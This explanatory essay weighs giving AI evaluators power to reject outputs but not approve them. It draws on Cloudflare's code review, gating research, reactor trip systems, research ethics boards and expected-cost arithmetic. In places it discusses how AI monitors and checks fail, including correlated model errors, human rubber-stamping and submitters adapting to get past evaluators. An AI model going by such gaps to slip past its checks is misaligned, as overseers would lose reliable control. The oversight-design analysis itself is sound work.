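# Granting AI Evaluators Authority to Reject Outputs but Not to Approve Them

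## What it means to let an AI evaluator reject but not approve

Many organisations now use an AI model, called an AI evaluator or AI judge, to check work produced by another model or a person. The evaluator reads a code change, a contract edit or a medical image and returns a verdict. When it builds the workflow, the organisation decides how much that verdict counts. Under one common arrangement, called veto-only authority, the evaluator can reject work but not approve it, so a human must still approve every high-stakes output.

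*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reviews code changes. When an engineer submits a merge request, a proposal to change the shared code, a program counts the changed lines and files. It assigns two AI agents to a change of ten lines or fewer, and seven or more to a large change or any change to security-sensitive files. Each specialist agent looks for problems in its own field and labels them critical, warning or suggestion. A coordinating model merges the duplicates, drops findings that it judges speculative or mistaken, and applies a fixed rubric. A single critical finding blocks the merge. Several warnings that together suggest a risky pattern withdraw any approval the system gave earlier. One warning in otherwise clean code does not block the merge, because Cloudflare deliberately tilted the rubric towards approval.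 A human reviewer with an urgent fix can comment "break glass" to force an approval regardless of what the agents found.

Cloudflare's coordinator can approve merge requests as well as block them, so the system is not veto-only. It would be veto-only if the coordinator sent a merge request with a clean result to a human instead of approving it.

### Terms and a running example

An AI evaluator with veto-only authority can reject an output or pass it, but cannot approve it. Rejecting an output stops it, either permanently or until a human overrules the rejection. Passing an output sends it on to a human without accepting it. Approving an output means accepting it, so that someone uses it, publishes it or acts on it. The opposite of veto-only authority is clearance, under which the AI's pass is final and no human checks the output. For example, no human would look at a medical scan that the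 software reads as normal.

A false rejection is the rejection of a sound output, and a false acceptance is the approval of a defective one. A veto-only evaluator can cause a false rejection on its own, but a false acceptance also requires a human to approve the output. Where the rules allow it, a human can override a rejection and let the output go forward.

The defect rate is the share of submitted outputs that are defective. A human or AI reviewer's catch rate is the share of defective outputs that the reviewer rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The rejection rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator rejects. It is usually the only one of these figures an organisation can read directly from its logs, because the others require knowing which outputs were defective.

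The running example is a batch of 10,000 outputs, 5% of them defective. The AI evaluator rejects 80% of the defective outputs (its catch rate) and 5% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). Everything it passes goes to a human, who catches 70% of the remaining defects and rejects no sound output. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the assumption that the human never rejects sound work is a simplification.

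### Grades of authority

An evaluator's power over the work it checks depends on what happens when it objects and what happens when it finds no problem.

| Grade | If the evaluator objects | If it finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | People can read the remarks; nothing stops | A human decides |
| Flag for human attention | The output gets a closer look from a person | A human decides |
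| Block until a human overrules | The output stops unless someone overrides | A human decides |
| Reject finally | The output stops | A human decides |
| Approve | The evaluator withholds approval, and may also hold a power listed above | The output can go ahead on the evaluator's word |

GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, has an AI assistant, Copilot, that by default leaves plain comments, which do not count towards the approvals a change needs. The AI company Anthropic set up its Code Review product to comment without approving or blocking. Flagging an output goes a little further than commenting on it, because it changes who reviews the output or how closely. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes a plan to have Cloudflare's agent for checking technical designs flag high-impact proposals for additional human review.

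One evaluator can hold several grades at once. Cloudflare's code reviewer also checks changes against the company's written standards. A breach of a standard that the company has adopted but does not yet enforce produces only a recommendation. Once Cloudflare moves the standard to "enforced", a breach of one of its mandatory rules leads the reviewer to withhold approval or block the merge, depending on severity. Reimann reports close to 230,000 flagged breaches over about four months, of which almost 16,000, or 7%, led the reviewer to withhold approval. (His opening paragraph speaks of 16,000 blocked merges, which is a different quantity, since one merge request can contain several breaches.)

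GitHub code review is a familiar human example of blocking. When a repository requires reviews, a reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge until that same reviewer approves, though an administrator can merge anyway. A veto-only AI could never lift its own block under this rule, so a person would need the right to override it.

When an AI evaluator's rejection is final, no person can overrule it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI model's instructions to improve them. One model drafts an edit, mechanical checks test it, and another model, called the Teacher, grades it. PROCTOR applies an edit only if it passes both the checks and the grading. The Teacher can reject an edit but cannot write or apply one, and its approval cannot override a failed check. A rejected edit goes back for revision. After three failed attempts,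 PROCTOR abandons the round and restores the last working version. Wahi describes no step at which a human could overrule the system.

Some products let users override some of an AI reviewer's rejections but not others. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation for its coding agent Codex, a user can grant one retry of an action that the reviewing model denied. The same model reviews the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

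"Veto-only" covers two quite different arrangements. If a human can lift the evaluator's block, people can still approve everything they could before, but they have to override a rejection deliberately. A false rejection then causes delay and takes up someone's attention. If rejection is final, an output needs both the evaluator's pass and a human's approval, and a falsely rejected output is lost unless its author can rework it. An organisation that adopts the rule "AI may reject but not approve" without specifying which arrangement it means has not yet decided whether humans can overrule the evaluator when it rejects sound work.

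GitHub administrators can now let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the required number for a pull request (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular file paths.

### Why a veto never makes a system more permissive

The main attraction of veto-only authority is a guarantee that holds however good or bad the evaluator is. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, built it into a classifier that reads a description of an AI project and rates the project's maturity from 1 (principles only) to 9 (proven in sustained operation). One language model proposes a level from the testing evidence. Six others each look for a stated gap in one area, such as the legality of the data, and can cap the level at 6 or 4. Ordinary program code takes the lowest of these numbers, with a further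 cap of 7 for regulated fields where the description mentions no certification. The result, ℓ*, goes to a presiding model, the "chief expert", which reads the whole file and proposes its own level, v. The final rating is

min(v, ℓ*)

The chief expert can confirm the panel's number or lower it, but a proposal to raise it has no effect. Its instructions state the same limit, and the code enforces it even if the model ignores them. Vasquez and colleagues wanted this limit because a single model doing the whole job tended to let an impressive result outweigh a stated deficiency.

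Vasquez and colleagues tested the classifier on ten graduate theses. For one, the evidence model proposed level 7 because the system was publicly available online. A cap lowered the rating to 4, and the chief expert noted the conflict but could not restore the 7. In the cases they audited, the chief expert never used its veto to lower a rating, so all the reductions came from the caps. The guarantee rests on the arithmetic. The theses had no expert ratings to compare against, so the test adds little evidence that the resulting ratings are more accurate.

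The same reasoning applies to any number of evaluators. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, studies gates, which are automatic checks that an AI agent's proposed action must pass before it runs. Separate gates might check permissions, the budget and the data behind the action. Each gate returns one of five responses, from least to most restrictive: admit, substitute (go ahead with a corrected value), degrade (go ahead in a reduced form), escalate, or block. The combined verdict is the most restrictive response any gate returns. Besanson's proposition is that adding a gate never makes the combined verdict more permissive, provided no gate rewrites the action, its context or the evidence.

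The proof is short. Number the responses from 1 (admit) to 5 (block) and let S be the set of numbers that the existing gates return. The combined verdict is max(S). For any new response x,

max(S ∪ {x}) ≥ max(S)

because adding a number to a set cannot lower its maximum. Besanson claims no novelty for the rule itself; XACML, a standard for access control, includes a "deny-overrides" setting that works in the same way.

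When an AI reviewer repairs the work it reviews, the repaired version needs to go through every check again. In one of Besanson's simulated purchase orders, the order value was 31.06, which passed the permissions gate because the authority cap was 35.54. The data gate then replaced a corrupted unit cost with a trusted one, which raised the order to 40.02, and the order went ahead over the cap. Besanson's remedy is to run every gate again on the changed action. GitHub has a comparable rule for Copilot's approvals, which lapse when the author adds new commits.

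The guarantee also depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose three gates each score an action from 0 to 1, and the system admits any action with a total of at least 2.5. If one gate scores 0, the other two can add up to only 2, so the system rejects the action. If the threshold were 2, the system would admit the action when the other two gates gave perfect scores. When scores are weighted, every gate keeps its veto only if the threshold exceeds the sum of all the weights minus the smallest. An organisation that includes an AI's rejection in an overall quality score can cancel the veto unintentionally.

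This guarantee doesn't hold if a reviewer can replace a decision as well as stop it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two small open-weight models review choices among seven policy options, then applied two rules to the same reviews. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the original choice. Under the narrow rule, it did so only if the review contained a correct, machine-checkable record that the original broke a binding constraint and the replacement did not. Of 96 choices that were already correct, the broad rule let each model replace 85 with worse ones, while the narrow rule left all 96 intact. The difference came entirely from how much authority each rule gave the reviews.

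The narrow rule that gave this protection also blocked some improvements. In a second set of tasks, some of the original choices were permissible but not the best available, and there the rule lowered the share that ended up at the best option by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. The tasks were synthetic and Ali planted the original choices, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real work, though the direction of both follows from the rules. When Ali added an explicit option to leave a choice alone, one model kept all 48 correct choices in that test and the other replaced all 48. That difference is a good reason to put the limit in code, as Vasquez and colleagues did, and not only in the prompt.

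### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not ensure that an evaluator is good at finding defects. An evaluator that never rejects anything satisfies it, and so does one that rejects everything. Besanson also shows that a combination of gates detects only the kinds of defect that at least one of its members detects. In the simulation, wrong but plausible-looking values passed every gate because none covered that kind of error. Malfunctions can also go unnoticed. RAIL treats a garbled reply from one of the six capping models as no cap. This prevents a fault from lowering a rating, but readers cannot tell from the final number whether an evaluator malfunctioned or found no reason to impose a cap.

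A larger omission is that people may behave differently once the evaluator is in place. The inequality compares the verdict before and after with the same S, so it assumes that every other check responds as it would have without the evaluator. A human approver is one of those checks, and may look less closely knowing that an AI has already looked. If the approver starts rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal, the workflow can let through more defective work than it did before the evaluator was added, even if nobody's formal permissions change. The people and models who submit work may also adapt once they learn what gets past the evaluator.

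Whether a veto-only evaluator helps therefore depends on three questions that proofs about gates cannot answer. The first is which error does more harm, since an evaluator that can only add rejections suits work where a defective output is much worse than a delayed or lost sound one. The second is how much work remains for people, who must still judge everything the evaluator passes and, where overrides exist, hear appeals against what it blocks. The third is why rejections become rare, when they do. The submitted work may have improved, or the evaluator may have stopped catching defects, and the rejection rate alone cannot distinguish the two. One way to find out is to add known bad items (seeded defects) to the stream and count how many the reviewers catch.

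## Shutdown systems and institutions that can stop but not start

Nuclear plants, railways, universities and computer systems all use some version of a rule that lets a machine or committee stop a process but not start it. Engineers and regulators adopted the rule long before anyone proposed it for AI evaluators. They had to decide who may restart a process, how to limit needless stops and what to record afterwards, and an organisation that gives an AI evaluator a veto has to make the same decisions.

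### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that automatically shuts it down when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Plant staff call this a "trip" or "scram." The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors, and its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* explains how one common design works.

Sensors measure quantities such as the pressure of the cooling water. For each sensor, an electronic switch compares the reading with a fixed value called the setpoint. In the manual's example, the switch trips when the pressure exceeds 2,385 pounds per square inch. If enough switches trip, the system opens two breakers on the line that powers the control rod drives. The control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, then fall into the core.

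The reactor's two trip breakers are wired in series, so opening either one releases all the control rods, shutting down the reactor. Each breaker stays closed only while a coil receives current, so a power failure also trips the reactor. Operators can trip it by hand as well. The protection system cannot restart the reactor, so people have to make that decision.

A needless reactor trip is expensive. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012) puts the downtime at about two days. If any single sensor could trip the reactor, every faulty sensor would shut the plant down for that long. Most trips therefore require two sensor channels out of three or four to agree.

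Suppose that each of four channels gives a false signal 1% of the time and misses a real one 1% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Under a two-out-of-four rule, a needless trip takes at least two false signals at once:

6(0.01)²(0.99)² + 4(0.01)³(0.99) + (0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.06%

If each of the four channels independently has a 1% chance of failing, the probability of a missed trip, which requires at least three to fail together, is about 0.0004%. The 1% is illustrative, and real channels are likely to differ. The figures for other rules show why designers settled on requiring two votes to trip.

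| Rule | Needless trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| All four | 0.000001% | 3.9% |
| Two of four, with one channel held in the tripped state | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
| Two of four, with one channel bypassed | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last two rows matter because technicians test the channels while the reactor is running. A channel under test normally counts as tripped, so one false signal from the other three is enough to shut the plant down. Bypassing the channel instead avoids most of these needless shutdowns but makes the system more likely to miss a real emergency. B&WOG, a group of reactor owners, asked the NRC to let plants bypass one faulty channel of the four indefinitely. The NRC had limited the bypass to 48 hours, after which the plant had to trip the channel.

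Quinn and colleagues counted 383 US reactor trips between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better design or procedure might have prevented. The protection system caused 16 of the 96. In eight of those 16, a component failed while a test was holding a channel in the tripped state. In five, nobody knew that part of the system had already tripped. The team suggested an automatic indicator for that condition and less frequent testing. With less frequent testing, a failed channel would go unnoticed for longer.

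### Restarting after a trip

On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey received an automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* (1985) attributes the failure to sticking in the attachment that should have opened the breakers when the current stopped. The design protected against a loss of power and the failure of one breaker, but both breakers relied on the same kind of part.

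Three days earlier, an operator had tripped the same reactor by hand at almost the same moment as an automatic signal. When that happens, the reactor shuts down whether or not the breakers respond to the automatic signal, so a successful shutdown can hide a broken safety system until someone examines the records.

In July 1983 the NRC sent every reactor operator a letter titled *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (an ATWS is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip). The letter called for programmes to ensure that, before restarting after an unscheduled shutdown, plants fully understood its cause and how the safety equipment had responded. It also sought a second automatic way of opening the breakers, so that one sticking part could not disable them. Despite the word "required", the letter was formally a request for information, and an operator that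 did not intend to adopt an item had to say so and give a safety basis.

In 1985 the NRC compared plants' procedures with a set of good practices drawn from the best replies. Under these practices, two people lead the review after a trip: a manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence, and an engineer trained in analysing such events. Before the plant restarts, they should know the sequence of events and the root cause, have dealt with that cause, and have confirmed that the main safety systems responded within their limits. If either objects to restarting, the plant stays shut until a review committee has considered the trip. At Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, the station manager had the final say, and the NRC accepted this. For some shutdowns, the NRC itself must approve the restart.

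After a trip, necessary or not, the review team decides whether the plant is now fit to run. But a person who overrides an AI evaluator usually has to decide whether the evaluator was wrong, because the output has not changed since the rejection.

Patricia Norry, an NRC administrator, estimated the paperwork for the reviews and other measures adopted after Salem at 50,233 hours a year.

### The record of reactor trips

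Plants report performance data to the NRC every quarter, and NRC inspectors check the reports. One measure is the number of unplanned trips per 7,000 hours (about 80% of a year) in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction. Counting only those hours prevents a plant from looking good merely because it was shut down for half the year.

Automatic trips became much rarer over time. The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives 0.64 per reactor in fiscal 1999 and 0.29 in fiscal 2008, although the rate rose to 0.75 in 2003. An NRC fact sheet describes a dramatic decrease over about 20 years. These yearly averages per reactor exclude manual trips, so they are not interchangeable with the 7,000-hour measure. Operators manually initiated 40 of the 96 trips that Quinn and colleagues examined.

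The NRC interprets the fall as evidence of fewer safety problems. This is reasonable because technicians regularly check that the channels still trip at the right value. Without such checks, failed sensors could equally explain a fall. The same ambiguity arises when an AI evaluator's rejections become rare.

Publishing the count can also influence the people who decide whether to trip. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, Riti (2026) says that an earlier NRC measure, which counted trips with a loss of normal cooling, raised concerns about unintended effects on operators' decisions. An operator who delayed a necessary trip to protect the plant's figures would defeat the purpose of having the power to trip. Riti wants the NRC to drop the measure that replaced it, partly because every unplanned trip already leads to an inspection.

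### Train protection

Train protection systems stop or slow a train when the driver fails to. Simple versions apply the brakes if the train passes a stop signal or approaches it too fast. More advanced ones continuously calculate how much track the train needs in order to stop. At speed v and with steady deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a

A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) that can slow by 0.8 metres per second every second needs 1,000 metres to stop. The system brakes when the distance to the signal falls to 1,000 metres plus a safety margin. A wider margin leaves more room for wet rails or worn brakes, but it also stops some trains whose drivers were about to brake anyway.

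A train protection system can apply the brakes but cannot drive the train, which on driverless metros is done by a separate function. After the system stops a train at a signal, the driver normally needs the signaller's permission to continue. A needless stop delays the passengers and the trains behind it. Onboard recorders store speed and braking, so investigators can later work out whether the driver or the system applied the brakes.

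Crews can usually switch off a faulty unit, because a broken detector would otherwise strand the train. The train then runs without that protection, so the railway needs strict rules on when a crew may switch a unit off. Reactor designers limited the equivalent bypass in hardware. A technician can bypass one of the two trip breakers to test it, but if anyone tries to bypass both, the bypasses open.

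### Research ethics boards

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board reviews federally funded research on people before it begins. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lets the board approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Under Section 46.112, officials of the university or hospital can refuse a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. The Food and Drug Administration's regulations contain the same rule (eCFR, *Review by institution*).

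The officials therefore have veto-only authority. The board can both approve and refuse studies, and the officials cannot overrule its refusal. This limit makes sense because the officials answer for the institution's grant income and reputation. If they could overrule the board, the party that gains from a study could approve it against the advice of the people protecting its subjects. At a company, the person who approves AI-reviewed work may have a similar conflict of interest because they have a deadline to meet.

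A board that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, in person or in writing. It can also suspend or end a study it has already approved if the researchers break its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution or board keeps the proposals, votes, reasons for refusals and a summary of disputed issues for at least three years.

Those files document the harm from approving a harmful study better than the harm from refusing a sound one. The required records include reports of injuries to subjects. If the board refuses a sound study, researchers lose time and future patients lose whatever it would have found, but the files can't show what those findings would have been. A reviewer judged only by the files would have reason to refuse too many studies.

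Several features of the regulations reduce the burden of review. Federal agencies introduced some of them in *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a revision published in the Federal Register. Most studies with no more than minimal risk no longer need a yearly re-review, and a study that runs at several US institutions generally has to use one board for all of them. Using one board makes it less likely that a sound study will meet an objection. If ten boards each objected independently to 5% of sound studies, about 40% of sound studies would meet at least one objection (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

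For low-risk studies and minor changes to approved ones, a single experienced member can review the proposal instead of the full board. That reviewer can approve the study but cannot refuse it; only the full board can do that, at a meeting with a majority of its members present. If the reviewer thinks a study on the official low-risk list carries more risk than that, the board must record the reasons. The reviewer has the opposite of a veto because the regulations are meant to prevent hasty refusals when the possible harm is small.

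### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security has a general version of the rule, called fail-safe defaults. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system refuses every request for access unless someone has granted permission.

They argue that an omission from a list of people who may open a file is more likely to be noticed than an omission from a list of people who may not. If an administrator forgets to put a colleague on the first kind of list, the colleague cannot open the file and complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the administrator leaves someone off the second kind, that person can read the file, and no one has any reason to complain.

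The system withholds access by default, and anyone who controls the file can grant it. A user who is needlessly refused has to request access and wait, and reviewers can trace what happened from a log of attempts and grants. Needless refusals are easier to detect here than with research boards, because the user knows they should have access, while a researcher cannot prove that a refused study would have been harmless.

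On its own, a veto-only AI evaluator works like a list of banned people. It stops the defects it recognises and lets everything else through. Requiring human approval makes the workflow more like a list of permitted people, because nothing goes ahead until someone grants permission. If the human approves outputs without checking them, the workflow loses this fail-safe default.

The principle also applies when the evaluator crashes or returns nonsense. RAIL's default is less cautious because it ignores a garbled reply from a capping model. A workflow built like the reactor's breakers would hold the output until it received a signal that the evaluator had finished its check.

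### Where the comparison with AI evaluators breaks down

The reactor and train systems compare a physical measurement with a limit that anyone can look up. A technician checks a reactor channel by feeding it a rising test signal and noting the value at which the switch trips. An AI evaluator, by contrast, judges questions such as whether a contract clause is too risky. Competent lawyers may disagree about the clause, and the model may give a different verdict when someone rewords the question.

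Seeded defects are the nearest equivalent to the technician's test signal, but they prove less. Pressure lies on a single scale, so a switch that trips at 2,385 should also trip at 2,500. An evaluator that catches ten seeded arithmetic errors may still miss a false citation. Unlike reactor pressure, the people and models that submit work may also adapt to get past the check.

Voting transfers only in part to AI evaluators. The benefit of two-out-of-four in the table depends on independent errors, which reactor designers try to ensure with separate sensors, wiring and power supplies. Even so, two breakers at Salem failed together because they shared a type of part. Four copies of one AI model, reading the same text under the same instructions, share far more than that, and if they all misread a clause in the same way, voting will not catch the error.

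Research boards are a closer precedent because they also give fallible opinions on complicated proposals. To guard against mistakes, the regulations require a majority vote, written reasons, a chance to reply, and minutes that a later reader can check. An organisation can easily ask for most of this from an AI evaluator, but the right of reply is harder to copy. A researcher's response goes back to the board that refused the study, much as a user's retry in Codex goes back to the model that denied the action, and the same reviewer may repeat its first error.

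Reactor trips are also rare enough to investigate one by one. About 104 reactors had 383 trips in five and a half years, roughly one per reactor every 18 months, and two qualified people could study each one. The evaluator in the running example rejects 875 of the 10,000 outputs it checks, 400 defective and 475 sound. No organisation could investigate each rejection as thoroughly as a plant investigates a trip, so most will get a brief look or none at all.

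The most important difference concerns the safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without growing danger while people find out what went wrong. A stationary train is usually in a safe state. A reactor with its rods down is close to one, but its fuel continues to give off heat. The reactor protection system is the standard example of a machine that can only stop things, but because of this heat it also has to start pumps and open valves in an accident.

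When an evaluator rejects work, whatever was there before stays in place. If it blocks a new feature, the old software keeps running and the company loses some time. If it blocks a fix for a security hole, the hole stays open, which is why Cloudflare lets engineers force through urgent fixes. Blocking a hospital's warning about a faulty device would leave patients using the device.

The research regulations normally require investigators to get the board's approval before they change an approved study, but investigators can make a change at once when it is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. Before an organisation gives an AI evaluator a veto, it can similarly identify the outputs whose rejection would let an ongoing harm continue. The evaluator should only flag those outputs, or someone on duty should be able to lift a block immediately.

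## When the difference in error costs justifies a veto

An AI veto can only add rejections, so an organisation that puts one before a human review trades some false acceptances for false rejections. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what each error costs, how many false acceptances the veto prevents and how many false rejections it causes.

### The threshold for rejecting an output

Let p be the probability that an output is defective, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Approving the output then has an expected cost of pA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Rejecting is cheaper when pA > (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

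p > R / (R + A)

The formula follows from choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each possible truth. Elkan (2001) states this principle for programs that sort cases into classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a false acceptance costs 20 times as much as a false rejection (A = 20R), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

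At that ratio, the 5% defect rate of the whole batch in the running example is just above the threshold. Without reviewers, discarding all 10,000 outputs would cost 9,500R and approving them all would cost 10,000R. Review helps by splitting the batch into groups with very different defect rates. Of the outputs that the AI rejects, 46% are defective, compared with 1.1% of the 9,125 that it passes.

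The formula needs a correction when a human reads whatever the AI passes. The human catches 70% of the remaining defects, so passing a defective output costs 0.3A on average, and the AI should reject only when

p > R / (R + 0.3A)

With A = 20R, this threshold is 14.3%. An organisation that sets its evaluator to reject at 4.8% fails to account for the fact that someone else will review the output, so it rejects sound work unnecessarily.

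The human's reading time is also a cost. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) addresses a similar three-way choice in medicine, deriving one probability of disease above which a doctor should test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Human review corresponds to the test. If each reading costs 0.1R and A = 20R, the lowest expected cost comes from approving outputs unread below a defect probability of about 0.7%, rejecting them above 12.9%, and having a human read everything in between.

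A veto-only evaluator can reject outputs above the upper threshold but can't approve those below the lower one, so it must send even the safest output to a person. This adds no cost in the running example, where 1.1% of the passed outputs are defective. But if a reading cost 0.2R, the lower threshold would rise to 1.4%, and human review of the passed outputs would cost more than it saved.

### Both must accept, or either may

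Economists have studied the same choice in organisations that screen projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; *American Economic Review* 1986) compares two ways of arranging a pair of fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if either does. If each reviewer independently accepts a given project with probability f, the probability that it goes ahead is f² in the hierarchy and f(2 − f) in the polyarchy. The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

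A veto-only AI followed by a human approver is a hierarchy of two reviewers with different error rates. In the running example, the AI misses 20% of defects and the human misses 30%, so a defect gets past both 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. If either could approve alone, a defect would get through unless both caught it, or 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of the time.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a hierarchy and a polyarchy differ only on projects that one reviewer accepts and the other rejects. The hierarchy refuses these projects and the polyarchy accepts them, so the hierarchy is better if they lose money on average. When good and bad projects are equally common and the gains and losses are the same size, this happens if a reviewer is more likely to accept a bad project than to refuse a good one. A larger share of bad projects, or larger losses from them, also favours the hierarchy if the reviewers'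 error rates stay the same.

The rules "accept only what both reviewers accept" and "accept everything except what either vetoes" select the same projects if both reviewers answer. If one gives no answer, the first rule rejects the project, which is the fail-safe default, while the second accepts it unless the other reviewer vetoes it.

### The running example, worked through

| Arrangement | Defective outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected | Total cost if A = 2R | Total cost if A = 20R |
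|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 150 | 0 | 300R | 3,000R |
| AI alone | 100 | 475 | 675R | 2,475R |
| AI veto, then human | 30 | 475 | 535R | 1,075R |
| Either may approve | 220 | 0 | 440R | 4,400R |

Adding the AI veto to human review prevents 120 false acceptances and causes 475 false rejections. The veto is worthwhile when 120A > 475R, or when A exceeds about 4R. The threshold formula gives the same result. The veto changes the outcome only for the 595 outputs that the AI rejects and the human would have approved. About 20% of these are defective, and the threshold R/(R + A) is below 20% when A exceeds about 4R.

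An organisation therefore needs to know only whether approving a defective output is clearly more than four times as bad as losing a sound one, not the exact values of A and R. This is probably true for a change to a payment system and probably false for a draft of an internal newsletter.

The total costs in the table leave out reading time. If rejections are final, the human has 875 fewer outputs to read, which slightly favors the veto. If people hear appeals against rejections, they still have to read some of those outputs. The assumption that the human never rejects sound work has little effect on the break-even point, which would move only from 3.96R to 3.76R if the human also rejected 5% of sound outputs. But the assumption does explain why letting either reviewer approve looks so bad in the table, since the second reviewer has no wrongly rejected work to approve.

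A third arrangement, from *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), has a human and an AI judge each case independently and a second human decide when they disagree. In the running example, this approves 87 defective outputs and rejects no sound ones, but requires 665 second readings. The veto approves only 30 defective outputs but rejects 475 sound ones, so it has a lower error cost than the tie-breaker only when A exceeds about 8.3R, again not counting reading time. At A = 6R, a final veto is better than a human alone, but having a second human decide the disputed cases would probably be better still.

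Berger and colleagues tested their rule on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The AI alone was more accurate than the combined rule on all six. But accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so these results can't show which method is best when one error is 20 times as bad as the other.

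### Three assumptions and what happens without them

The 6% figure assumes that the human and the AI make errors independently, so that the human is as good at catching the defects the AI missed as at catching any others. But some defects are hard for everyone to catch. In the worst case, the human would miss all 100 defects that get past the AI. The veto would then prevent only 50 false acceptances, and A would have to exceed 9.5R to justify it.

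The truth probably lies between these extremes. In all six of their datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people and machines agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. In five of the six, people agreed with machines less than with each other, which is a reason to pair a human with an AI instead of another human.

AI models' judgments are more strongly correlated with one another. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score falling above or below a cut-off, and estimated how strongly two models' scores moved together on cases of the same kind. Among openly available models from different families,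 the correlation averaged about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

If the AI and the human in the running example had a correlation of 0.6, about 13% of defects would get past both. The workflow would approve about 64 defective outputs instead of 30, and the break-even point would rise to about 5.5R. A correlation of 0.6 may well be too high for a person and a model, so these figures are closer to a pessimistic estimate than a central one.

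The example gives every defect the same cost. Elkan (2001), announcing a paper with Zadrozny, noted that in many applications the cost of a mistake differs from one case to the next. The documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a credit card fraud example in which the cost depends on the amount of each transaction. An organisation can likewise set a lower rejection threshold for code that moves money than for code that changes the colour of a button.

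The average cost of a defect can mislead, because the veto's benefit comes entirely from the 120 defects that only the AI stops. Suppose defects cost 20R on average, but those 120 are mostly small slips and average 3R each, while the expensive defects are subtle enough to get past both reviewers. The veto would then prevent 360R of harm and cause 475R.

The simple comparison between the arrangements assumes that the human stays as careful as before. Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers choose how strict to be, assuming they want to maximise profit. Reviewers in a hierarchy then set a laxer standard than reviewers in a polyarchy, because each knows that the other also checks the project. So some relaxation is sensible, even before fatigue or misplaced trust in the AI adds to it. This relaxation can also change which arrangement does better. In one of their worked cases, the polyarchy did better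 when most projects were bad, whereas with fixed error rates the hierarchy does better.

The higher the AI's catch rate, the less careful the human can be before the workflow misses more defects than a careful human working alone. In the running example, a human who approved everything would let through the 100 defects that the AI missed, fewer than the 150 that a careful human lets through alone. However, the veto would then be justified only if a missed defect cost more than 9.5R. If the AI caught 50% of defects instead of 80%, it would miss 250, and the human would have to catch at least 40% of those just to match a careful human working alone.

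### Adding more AI vetoes

An organisation that finds one AI veto useful may want several of these gates in a row. If their errors were independent, each one would multiply the odds that a surviving output is sound by the same factor. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models gates whose errors partly overlap. In his model, each defective output has its own probability of getting past a gate. Some defects are easy to spot, and others get past nearly every gate. The first gate removes mostly easy ones, so the defects that reach the second are harder to catch.

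In Han's first example, half of the outputs are defective. Each gate passes 30% of the defects on average, and any two gates' verdicts on the same defect have a correlation of 0.3. The second gate passes about 51% of the defects that survive the first, and the third passes about 62% of those that remain. After five gates, 95.3% of the surviving outputs are sound, compared with 99.8% if the gates were independent. If 10% of the defects always passed, adding gates could not raise the sound share above 91%.

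Those figures assume that the gates never reject sound work. In a second example, Han lets each sound output vary too, so that a gate accepts 67% of them on average. For 1,000 outputs, half of them sound, his assumptions imply these survivors:

| Gates | Sound outputs left | Defective outputs left | Share of survivors that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
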